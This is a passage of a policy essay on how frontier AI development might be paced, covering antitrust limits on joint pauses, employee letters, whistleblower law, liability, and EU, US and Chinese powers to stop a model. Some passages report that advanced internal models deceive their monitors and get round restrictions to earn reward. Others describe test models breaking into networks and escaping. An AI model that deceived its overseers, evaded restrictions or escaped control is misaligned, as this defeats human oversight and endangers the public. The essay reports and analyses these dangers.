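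Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that judges might be more sympathetic to safety arguments about frontier AI, because the disasters would mostly hurt people outside any transaction. But a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out. State attorneys general could also sue, even if the federal government chose not to.

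Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, offers several remedies. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research projects under the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual harm, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could extend it to temporary restrictions that respond to a specific danger and are open to review. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. A similar exemption for AI would protect a developer that warned others about a failed test, but not a joint pause that followed.

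Regulators could reduce the antitrust risk somewhat without Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. In new guidelines, they could explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance. These measures would reassure the companies about federal enforcement but wouldn't stop states or customers from suing. The most complete solution is a law that requires developers to stop at certain thresholds, because companies that stop to obey a law aren't conspiring with each other.

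Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver that would let developers coordinate on safety. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* confirms that existing exemptions give only partial protection, and warns that companies must also consider trade secrets, export controls and directors' duties to shareholders. An American waiver wouldn't solve the problem in other countries. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that in Europe there is nobody to ask for an equivalent.

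Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies have questioned the waiver because it might strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that agree to develop models more slowly can also spend less on research and keep charging for old products. Customers would find it hard to tell such a deal from a safety measure. A waiver would be much easier to defend if it covered only a published limit on the most capable models, expired after a year and excluded any discussion of prices or customers. Government lawyers should also attend the meetings.

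The American Conservative objects instead that regulation would crush new companies with burdens only large ones can afford. That is a good argument against requiring extensive paperwork from every developer, but a much weaker one against a limit on only the largest training runs, which new companies can't afford anyway.

### Whether to slow down, and who sets the pace

Mark Zuckerberg argues that no industry-wide slowdown is needed because each company can deal with its own problems. He welcomed the White House Accord as a significant step that should give people more confidence in each company's technology. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all delayed models in 2026 without any agreement, which gives his position some support. A common slowdown would also penalize careful companies for other companies' failures.

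But all of those delays were short or left the company free to sell other models. For a delay of a few weeks, the payoff of 0 for holding back alone may be too pessimistic, and Zuckerberg's approach could well be enough. A two-year delay would probably lose the company its place in the market, and its own share of the damage from a disaster would rarely be large enough to justify that loss. Zuckerberg would need to explain why a company would accept it voluntarily.

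Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere and that competition makes AI more dangerous. But he thinks Anthropic is winning the race, and argues that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. He compares the embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. Bank supervisors have some power because the government requires banks to admit them. He expects that evaluators working beside far better-paid Anthropic employees would eventually apply for jobs there.

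Whether a slowdown favours the leader depends on the kind of limit. Suppose one company scores 100 on some measure of capability and another scores 80, and both normally improve by 5 points a month. If a speed limit allows each company 2 points a month, the leader stays 20 points ahead indefinitely. If a ceiling stops everyone at 105, the leader reaches it after one month and the follower catches up four months later. Amodei's September plan includes limits on the rate of progress, and he wrote that pacing needn't sacrifice commercial advantage, so Karpf has reason to be suspicious. OpenAI's thresholds are closer to ceilings, though the first company to meet the safety conditions could proceed without the others.

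Karpf's objection is strongest against letting the companies decide the details. It doesn't show that the leader's proposals are wrong, and Amodei also wants legislation that would bind Anthropic. Someone without shares in any developer should choose the limit and appoint the evaluators. Otherwise, competitors will reasonably suspect that the rules favour whoever wrote them.

Amodei uses the idea of a "race to the top" to answer people who think competition can only make companies less careful. In his November essay, he admits that although a leading company has more influence over the others, staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says the idea doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

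If a company that proceeds alone loses enough recruits, a prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators, made on the day Amodei's essay appeared, suggests that companies feel this pressure. But accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than a long halt, and OpenAI gave its evaluators less access than Anthropic gave its own. The promise to stop dangerous models spread in the same way after 2023, and the companies that had copied it then added exceptions based on what competitors do. For the race to the top to sustain a long delay, many talented people would have to refuse to work for a company that proceeded alone, even while it was gaining a lead.

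## Pressure from staff, investors, courts and the public

If the researchers who train a model refuse to work on it, or leave for a competitor, their company loses time that it can't easily recover. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff used the threat of leaving to bring Altman back as chief executive. No developer's staff are known to have made such a threat on that scale to stop a model.

Amodei relies on a gentler pressure from recruits who choose a company for its safety practices. Mowshowitz likes the effect but worries that some candidates praise whatever they think will help them fit in at Anthropic. The companies they turn down would then overestimate how much these practices matter to recruits.

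### The letter from 1,224 employees

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures by the next day, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one.

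*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list from the first day, with 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. According to a count that evening, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind.

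Those are small minorities, but they included some very senior people: Amodei, Pachocki, Jared Kaplan (who must approve Anthropic's riskiest releases) and Saachi Jain (OpenAI's head of safety). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So the staff who signed weren't defying management. Within four months, Amodei and Pachocki had each published a plan for slowing down, but they already held the letter's views when they signed it, and there is no evidence that it changed their minds.

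Nate Soares called the letter "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz defends the vague wording because it let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger was. He is probably right that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer names, but a company could endorse this one without changing any of its releases. The same 330 people would have put far more pressure on OpenAI if they had promised to stop work on any model that failed a stated test.

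### Resignations and leaks

Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported in February that several employees had gone further than signing, either quitting in protest or warning publicly about the technology. An Anthropic researcher announced his departure on 9 February, and the company's new safety policy, which dropped its general promise to pause, took effect on 24 February.

Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of gambling with humanity's future. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits him with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream. Amodei published his first essay on pacing within days. The resignation may have helped people take the essay seriously, but Amodei gave other reasons for writing it. Quitting also has a drawback for anyone who wants the company to be careful, because it removes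 somebody who might have objected to the next model.

Staff who stay can have more influence if they have evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI released a model even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "off", and later admitted that this was "the wrong call", according to NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products*. Seventeen months later, OpenAI's researchers objected to GPT-6.1 Astra with bad test results to support them, and the company held the model back. This is the best example of staff influencing a release, though nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of their objections from that of the test results.

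The Axios report of 24 November by Mills, based on more than two dozen sources, described much wider doubts at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, two of these doubts are that reinforcement learning can teach a model to get round its restrictions to earn a reward, and that some of the most advanced internal models give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* quotes one researcher who told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The report shows that these arguments are happening, but not how many of the two companies' roughly 16,000 employees on LinkedIn share the doubts.

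Six days later, Anthropic announced its pretraining delay. According to Business Today, it had already told Axios that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. If that was the same delay, publicity from the report can't have caused it. The doubts behind the report may have caused it, since staff could have raised them internally for weeks before speaking to a journalist.

### What a whistleblower can disclose

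In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies. They asked for protection from retaliation, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Three months later, a Senate subcommittee heard testimony from former OpenAI insiders.

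California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees from retaliation if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. They may also report that the company has broken SB 53. The company can't punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate, and it can't use a contract to silence them. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

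Suppose managers hid the test in which Larch broke into a replica of a hospital network. A member of the safety team who believed that Larch could cause a catastrophe could take the result to the attorney general. If the company fired her, she would have to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. A sales manager who saw the result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal activity. SB 53 wouldn't protect either of them for calling a reporter.

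The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors and employees in any job. They could report a company's failure to respond to a substantial danger even if the company had broken no law, and could seek reinstatement and double back pay if it retaliated. This would help the sales manager. But under either law, the evidence only reaches an official, who may have no power to stop Larch.

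### Making the developer pay

Courts usually act after harm has occurred, so liability affects a release mainly through what the company expects to pay. In the earlier example, releasing a model immediately carries a 1% chance of a $500 billion loss, and a delay costing $2 billion cuts the chance to 0.4%. The company waits only if it expects to bear more than two-thirds of the loss. Lawsuits can raise its share, but the effect depends on which liability rule the courts apply.

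If the company must pay for the whole loss however careful it was, waiting saves it $3 billion, so it waits. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would consider the delay reasonable care, the company has an even stronger reason to wait, because it would owe nothing if it waited and expect to pay $5 billion in damages if it didn't. But if hackers used the model to cause the disaster and the court put 70% of the blame on them, the company's expected damages if it didn't wait would fall to $1.5 billion, which is less than the cost of the delay.

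| What the company expects to pay | Waiting saves it | With a $2bn delay, it will |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the loss | $0.3bn | release |
| The whole loss, however careful it was | $3bn | wait |
| The whole loss, but only if it didn't wait | $5bn | wait |
| 30% of the loss, but only if it didn't wait | $1.5bn | release |
| Everything it has, when it is worth $100bn | $0.6bn | release |
| An insurance premium that reflects the risk | $3bn | wait |
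| An insurance premium that ignores the risk | Nothing | release |

In the fifth row, the loss is larger than the company's worth, *W*, so waiting saves the company only (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *W*. The company therefore waits only if *W* is greater than the cost of the delay divided by (*p*₀ − *p*₁). In this example that is about $333 billion, whether the disaster would cost $500 billion or $50 trillion. Anthropic, worth well over $1 trillion, exceeds that threshold. If the delay cost $100 billion, however, the company would have to be worth nearly $17 trillion. Even perfect courts couldn't make any existing developer accept a delay that expensive, and no courts would remain after human extinction.

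Insurance could help because the company pays for it before the release. Suppose the law required cover for the full $500 billion. An insurer that aimed only to break even would charge $5 billion for an immediate release and $2 billion after the delay, so even a company worth $100 billion would save $3 billion by waiting. This would work only if the insurer could tell how much safer the delay had made the model. If it charged the same price either way, insurance would make matters worse, because the company would no longer lose anything in a disaster.

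Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and none could cover a $500 billion loss alone. The American nuclear industry had a similar problem. Each plant's operator buys about $500 million of private insurance, and the operators jointly owe roughly another $16 billion if one of them has a serious accident. A pool like that would give AI developers a good reason to watch one another, but $16 billion would cover only about 3% of a $500 billion loss.

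In September, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that American law already bans dangerous technologies and punishes companies for the damage their products cause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). One advantage of relying on liability is that nobody has to predict which danger will materialise. Another is that a harmless model doesn't have to wait for an official's approval.

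Amodei wants both liability and regulation. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with an AI law shouldn't protect them. Otherwise, a developer that had passed every required test would have little financial reason to act on a danger the tests had missed. The limits of liability support his view that it isn't enough by itself. It works best for losses that a company can pay, and a regulator is most useful when losses would exceed that amount.

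Lawsuits have had some effect where the victims were identifiable. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A year later, the company announced it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations. It cited press reports and questions from regulators, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason.

### Shareholders and customers

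Shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, but they can sell, and a lower share price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money.

The timing makes it doubtful that the 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares on 30 November was a reward for the delay it announced that day. The shares were already up 10.5% by early afternoon in New York, and finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026) attributed this to a rebound in AI stocks, after Anthropic had lost 26.5% in its first days of trading. The news site Common Dreams reports that Amodei published his essay on Monday night. If so, the market had already closed, and the rise can't have been a response to it. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), on a German investment site, lists other possible causes, including rumours of strong November revenue and the shares' addition to MSCI's global indexes.

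The share price over the following days is more informative. By 3 December the shares had risen from $106.45 to $121.04, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Just Got More Good News. Is the AI Stock a Buy?* (2026), which attributed the rise to favourable analysts' ratings, the MSCI listing and Anthropic's research on cryptography. Investors had had three days to punish the company for a six-week delay and had not done so, but there is no evidence that they rewarded it for the delay.

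Investors reacted differently to the idea of a slowdown across the industry. On 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Nvidia fell 3%, AMD 4% and Intel 6%. SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, fell 11%, though Altman had also said that OpenAI wouldn't list its shares this year. Chipmakers have more to lose from a training pause than developers, who can keep selling the models they already have. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected no "material slowdown" in the AI companies' growth.

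A company planning to sell shares may still act cautiously. OpenAI announced its two-week pause in August, while both it and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Customers often push for fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic designed its September updates partly to answer complaints about cost, data sharing and a model that refused too many requests. Customers don't seem to have punished Anthropic for its caution or its accidents. Its revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter to $17 billion in the third quarter, when it disclosed three break-ins and paused some training.

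Customers can force a company to withdraw a model by complaining about it. The model that had felt "off" to OpenAI's testers in April 2025 flattered users so heavily that they complained, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. But users can't complain about a model that only the company's staff can use, or about deception they don't notice.

### Campaigns, politicians and polls

Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in September 2025 to demand that the company stop. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that month.

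In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute sought wide support for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Unlike many calls for a pause, this one included a condition for resuming, but the organisers didn't name anyone to judge when scientists agreed. It also didn't require companies to make any immediate decision, because none claimed to have built superintelligence.

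Polls suggest that many Americans would accept slower progress. In spring 2025 Gallup asked more than 3,000 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Of those asked, 80% chose to keep the rules and 9% chose faster development. The institute, which campaigns on the issue, polled about 2,000 adults that autumn. A combined 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or shouldn't be developed until it was proven safe and controllable. Neither question mentioned the possible downsides of waiting, such as later medical treatments, so the answers are a poor guide to how voters would feel once a halt had lasted more than a year.

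Politicians have used the staff's warnings to demand action. After the November report, Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year, and Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly. In September, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until federal rules were in place.

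No one has shown that any of this pressure made a company hold back a model. OpenAI and Anthropic attributed their delays to incidents, test results or their own standards, but they would have reason to say so even if they had given in to pressure. Outside pressure had a more visible effect on what companies disclosed. Google, for example, revealed Gemini's break-ins after questions from the Wall Street Journal. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies could make false statements riskier. The agency can act against deceptive business practices, which might include announcing a pause that never happened, but it has no system for approving models before release.

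Companies put pressure on politicians too. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws. According to Common Dreams, the draft would also have stopped the government from blocking dangerous models except when catastrophe was imminent. Bullock agreed with much of Amodei's November essay but didn't believe the company would lobby for it. He suggested that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.

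## Laws that let a government stop or withdraw a model today

Staff, investors and voters can discourage the release of a dangerous model, while a government can make it illegal. Few governments have given themselves that power.

Most frontier AI laws only require disclosure. Suppose Larch, the imaginary model from earlier, breaks into a replica of a hospital network during testing. A disclosure law forbids the developer to hide the result, but the developer can legally publish it and release Larch the same day. Under a law that allows a stop, an official can forbid the release or make the developer withdraw the model.

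The European Union's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI allow authorities to stop a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are disclosure laws. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 and the UK AI Security Institute depend on developers volunteering.

| Regime | Type | Decision point | Trigger | Decider | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Company's promise to stop | Training, internal use, release and after | The developer finds the risk unacceptable | The developer | None of its own, but the Commission enforces the Act behind it |
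| EU AI Act | Stop | Release and after, with internal use in dispute | A breach of the Act, or serious concern about large-scale risk | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | Release, with reports on internal use | Training above a set amount of computing | The developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Disclosure | Release, with reports on internal use | Training above a set amount of computing | The developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
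| US executive order | Voluntary testing | Before release to trusted partners | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | The developer | None |
| China's filing rules | Stop | Before public launch | A public service that could influence opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary testing | Whenever the developer agrees | An agreement with the developer | The developer | None |

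### Larch under the AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

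Under that chapter, Larch's developer first decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable, as it does under the Seoul commitments. It sets limits in advance for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and may continue to develop, release or use Larch only if the risk stays within them. Otherwise it must add safeguards and, if necessary, keep Larch off the market or withdraw it. It sends the AI Office a report explaining its decision, normally before release, but doesn't have to wait for an answer.

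The European Commission, the EU's executive, can overrule that judgement. The AI Office is part of the Commission and does most of the work. It can go through four stages:

1. It demands documents and other information from the developer. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must set a deadline and warn of possible fines for false or incomplete answers.
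2. If the answers are insufficient, it can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.
3. It can ask the developer to obey the Act, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, a demand for extra safeguards requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article attaches no such condition to a withdrawal, which has only to be necessary and appropriate.
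4. It can fine a developer that refuses. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the company a right to be heard first and lets the EU's Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The European Commission's power to evaluate models is unusually strong. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), inspectors can demand as much access as the company's own employees have, including access to the weights. They can also make the company switch off logs that would record what they looked at. METR has comparable access at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic agreed to it. If the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with developers in at least the previous 12 months, which would count against Accenture because Anthropic pays it.

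The same regulation lets the Commission act before it opens formal proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, it can order a developer to keep a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning one based on evidence that looks sufficient at first sight. This rightly lets the Commission act while the facts are still uncertain. However, the Act's own articles on evaluations, measures and fines don't mention emergency orders, so a developer might well challenge in court the Commission's right to give itself this power.

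The fines are large enough to matter. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If its last quarter only matched its third, its maximum fine in 2027 would be about $1.5 billion. In the earlier example, a worldwide delay costs a company $2 billion and reduces its own expected losses by only $0.3 billion, for a net cost of $1.7 billion. Even if the company were sure to be fined $1.5 billion, it would be slightly better off releasing the model.

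But the Commission can only keep a model off the European market. If Europe accounted for a fifth of the company's sales, obeying would cost it about $0.4 billion, and the threat of the fine would be more than enough to make it comply. The company would hold Larch back in Europe and sell it everywhere else, so a criminal in another country could still use it to attack a hospital in Lyon.

### Models that are still inside the company

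Whether the Act applies to a model before its release is much less certain. The Act exempts research, testing and development on models that aren't yet on the market, though Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and lawyers disagree with the Commission about whether the Act applies to it.

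Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as one did at Hugging Face. On this reading, the Commission could act after an escape but couldn't require the developer to prevent one, which would be too late for the most dangerous tests.

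Everyday use by a company's own staff can bring a model under the AI Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this can happen when a developer builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The Act exempts some purely internal uses, but not those of models with systemic risk. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

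The Commission could therefore plausibly argue that it can restrict a model that OpenAI's staff use to write code, even if no customer ever uses it. But the Act applies to systems that companies put into service in the EU, and most of these staff work in California. A company could also describe much of its internal use as research. Until a court decides these questions, the Act is not a reliable way to stop internal deployment, and it is even less useful for stopping a training run.

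### Questions from Brussels

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. So far it is known to have used only the power to ask questions.

In late August the EU sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Many concerned copyright and training data. Others asked the most advanced developers how they secured their models, used outside evaluators and monitored models after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered some documents about their break-ins, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

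On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more specific questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026) that companies must report such incidents and had done so, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

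By the start of December, the Commission had announced no evaluation, withdrawal or fine. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that a group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament had urged EU leaders to back the full range of sanctions. The group also wanted the EU to be able to check developers' claims, because the strictest duties depend largely on what companies declare about themselves.

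The Commission had some reason to be patient. It had held these powers for only four months, and a hasty withdrawal order could have failed in court and made the next one harder to issue. But OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than two weeks after the first requests, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra 11 days after the November questions. If the Commission needs several months to evaluate a model, the developer will usually have replaced it by then.

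Staffing may be part of the reason. Virkkunen said that just over 40 people work in the AI Office's safety unit (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Still, the legal powers have improved the Commission's position. Earlier in 2026 it had to press Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos Preview, and a spokesperson said it would secure access, if needed, once its powers began in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

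The EU can also ban a whole kind of AI system by law, without judging models one at a time. Since 2 December, it has banned the sale and use of AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the percentage for ignoring a request to withdraw a frontier model. A ban like this is practical when lawmakers can describe the forbidden product in advance, which they can't yet do for a model that might escape its developer's control.

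### What the American states enacted

California's SB 1047 would have banned the release of a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no such ban.

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and describe their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Developers can continue without waiting for an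 official to approve any of these reports.

SB 53 makes a company's own stopping rule partly enforceable. If a large developer breaks its published framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.05% of the $2 billion cost of delay in the earlier example, so the penalty matters mainly for the publicity it would bring. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

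New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment, enacted in March 2026, removed the ban and brought most of the law into line with California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

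The final law dropped the ban. This matters more than the bill's short wording might suggest, because a court could have used the ban to judge a release by its danger rather than by the accuracy of the paperwork. But nobody knew what "unreasonable" would mean for a frontier model, and a developer might have found out only after a disaster.

Two other California bills concern the people who check models. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and would give certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Certification would be voluntary, so a developer that lost its certificate could still release the model. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct.

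Even the disclosure laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Washington's 30-day look

Executive Order 14409 directed several agencies to design a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models before release. Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview.

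Larch's developer could ask the government whether the model qualified as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency would decide using a classified test of hacking ability. If Larch qualified, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, which officials would help choose. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking wouldn't qualify.

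If government testers then watched Larch break into a hospital network, they could warn hospitals and urge the developer to wait, but they couldn't force it to. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for developing or releasing a model.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made the review mandatory and that a later one allowed 90 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the final text as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation. It interprets the order as an attempt to achieve much the same result as mandatory approval through voluntary participation.

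That could work while developers want the government's goodwill. If Microsoft is counted, the five largest American developers other than Meta have agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that, on the day of the order, OpenAI asked for such tests to become mandatory. But goodwill is least dependable when a company has a strong commercial reason to release a model that has failed its tests.

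No federal authority in the United States has a general power to block the release of an AI model, but officials have narrower powers. They can prosecute people who use AI to break into computers, and they can use export controls to restrict what companies send abroad. The Pentagon can also label a company a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. This puts commercial pressure on the company but doesn't stop it from releasing a model. The Pentagon applied the label to Anthropic in early 2026, after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of its models, and Anthropic sued.

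The administration opposes measures to stop or delay models mainly because of competition. The order credits America's lead in AI to its companies' talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It calls for rapidly deploying the best and most secure technology against threats to the country. Trump has argued that existing law is enough, and the White House Accord is also voluntary.

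The point about defence doesn't rule out a power to block general release, because the order itself envisages early access for trusted partners. The competition argument is stronger against long halts than against a power that officials would use rarely and for only a few weeks at a time.

A better argument for the administration's position is that a president could abuse a veto over models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that even a government role in choosing trusted partners could lead to "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the government. The dispute with Anthropic makes that fear reasonable. The risk of abuse is a good reason to give any such power to an independent body, require it to publish its reasons and allow a quick appeal to a court.

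The politics may change. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. A bill letting an agency block models would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

### China's filing system

China already requires something close to approval before release. Since August 2023, anyone offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people has had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A company can't lawfully launch such a service until the regulator accepts the filing.

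The company first checks its own model. Technical requirements from 2024 list 31 risks, including content that undermines the socialist system, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Reviewers read at least 4,000 samples of the training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The company also prepares at least 2,000 test questions. Testers try 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

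The regulator's provincial office reviews the results and can test the service before passing the application to Beijing. If a company launches without filing, officials can order it to suspend the service.

Larch could pass these tests and still be able to break into a hospital's computer systems, because the requirements focus on what a model tells its users and hardly address what it could do as an agent. They also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, and they don't clearly cover a company that publishes its model's weights for others to download.

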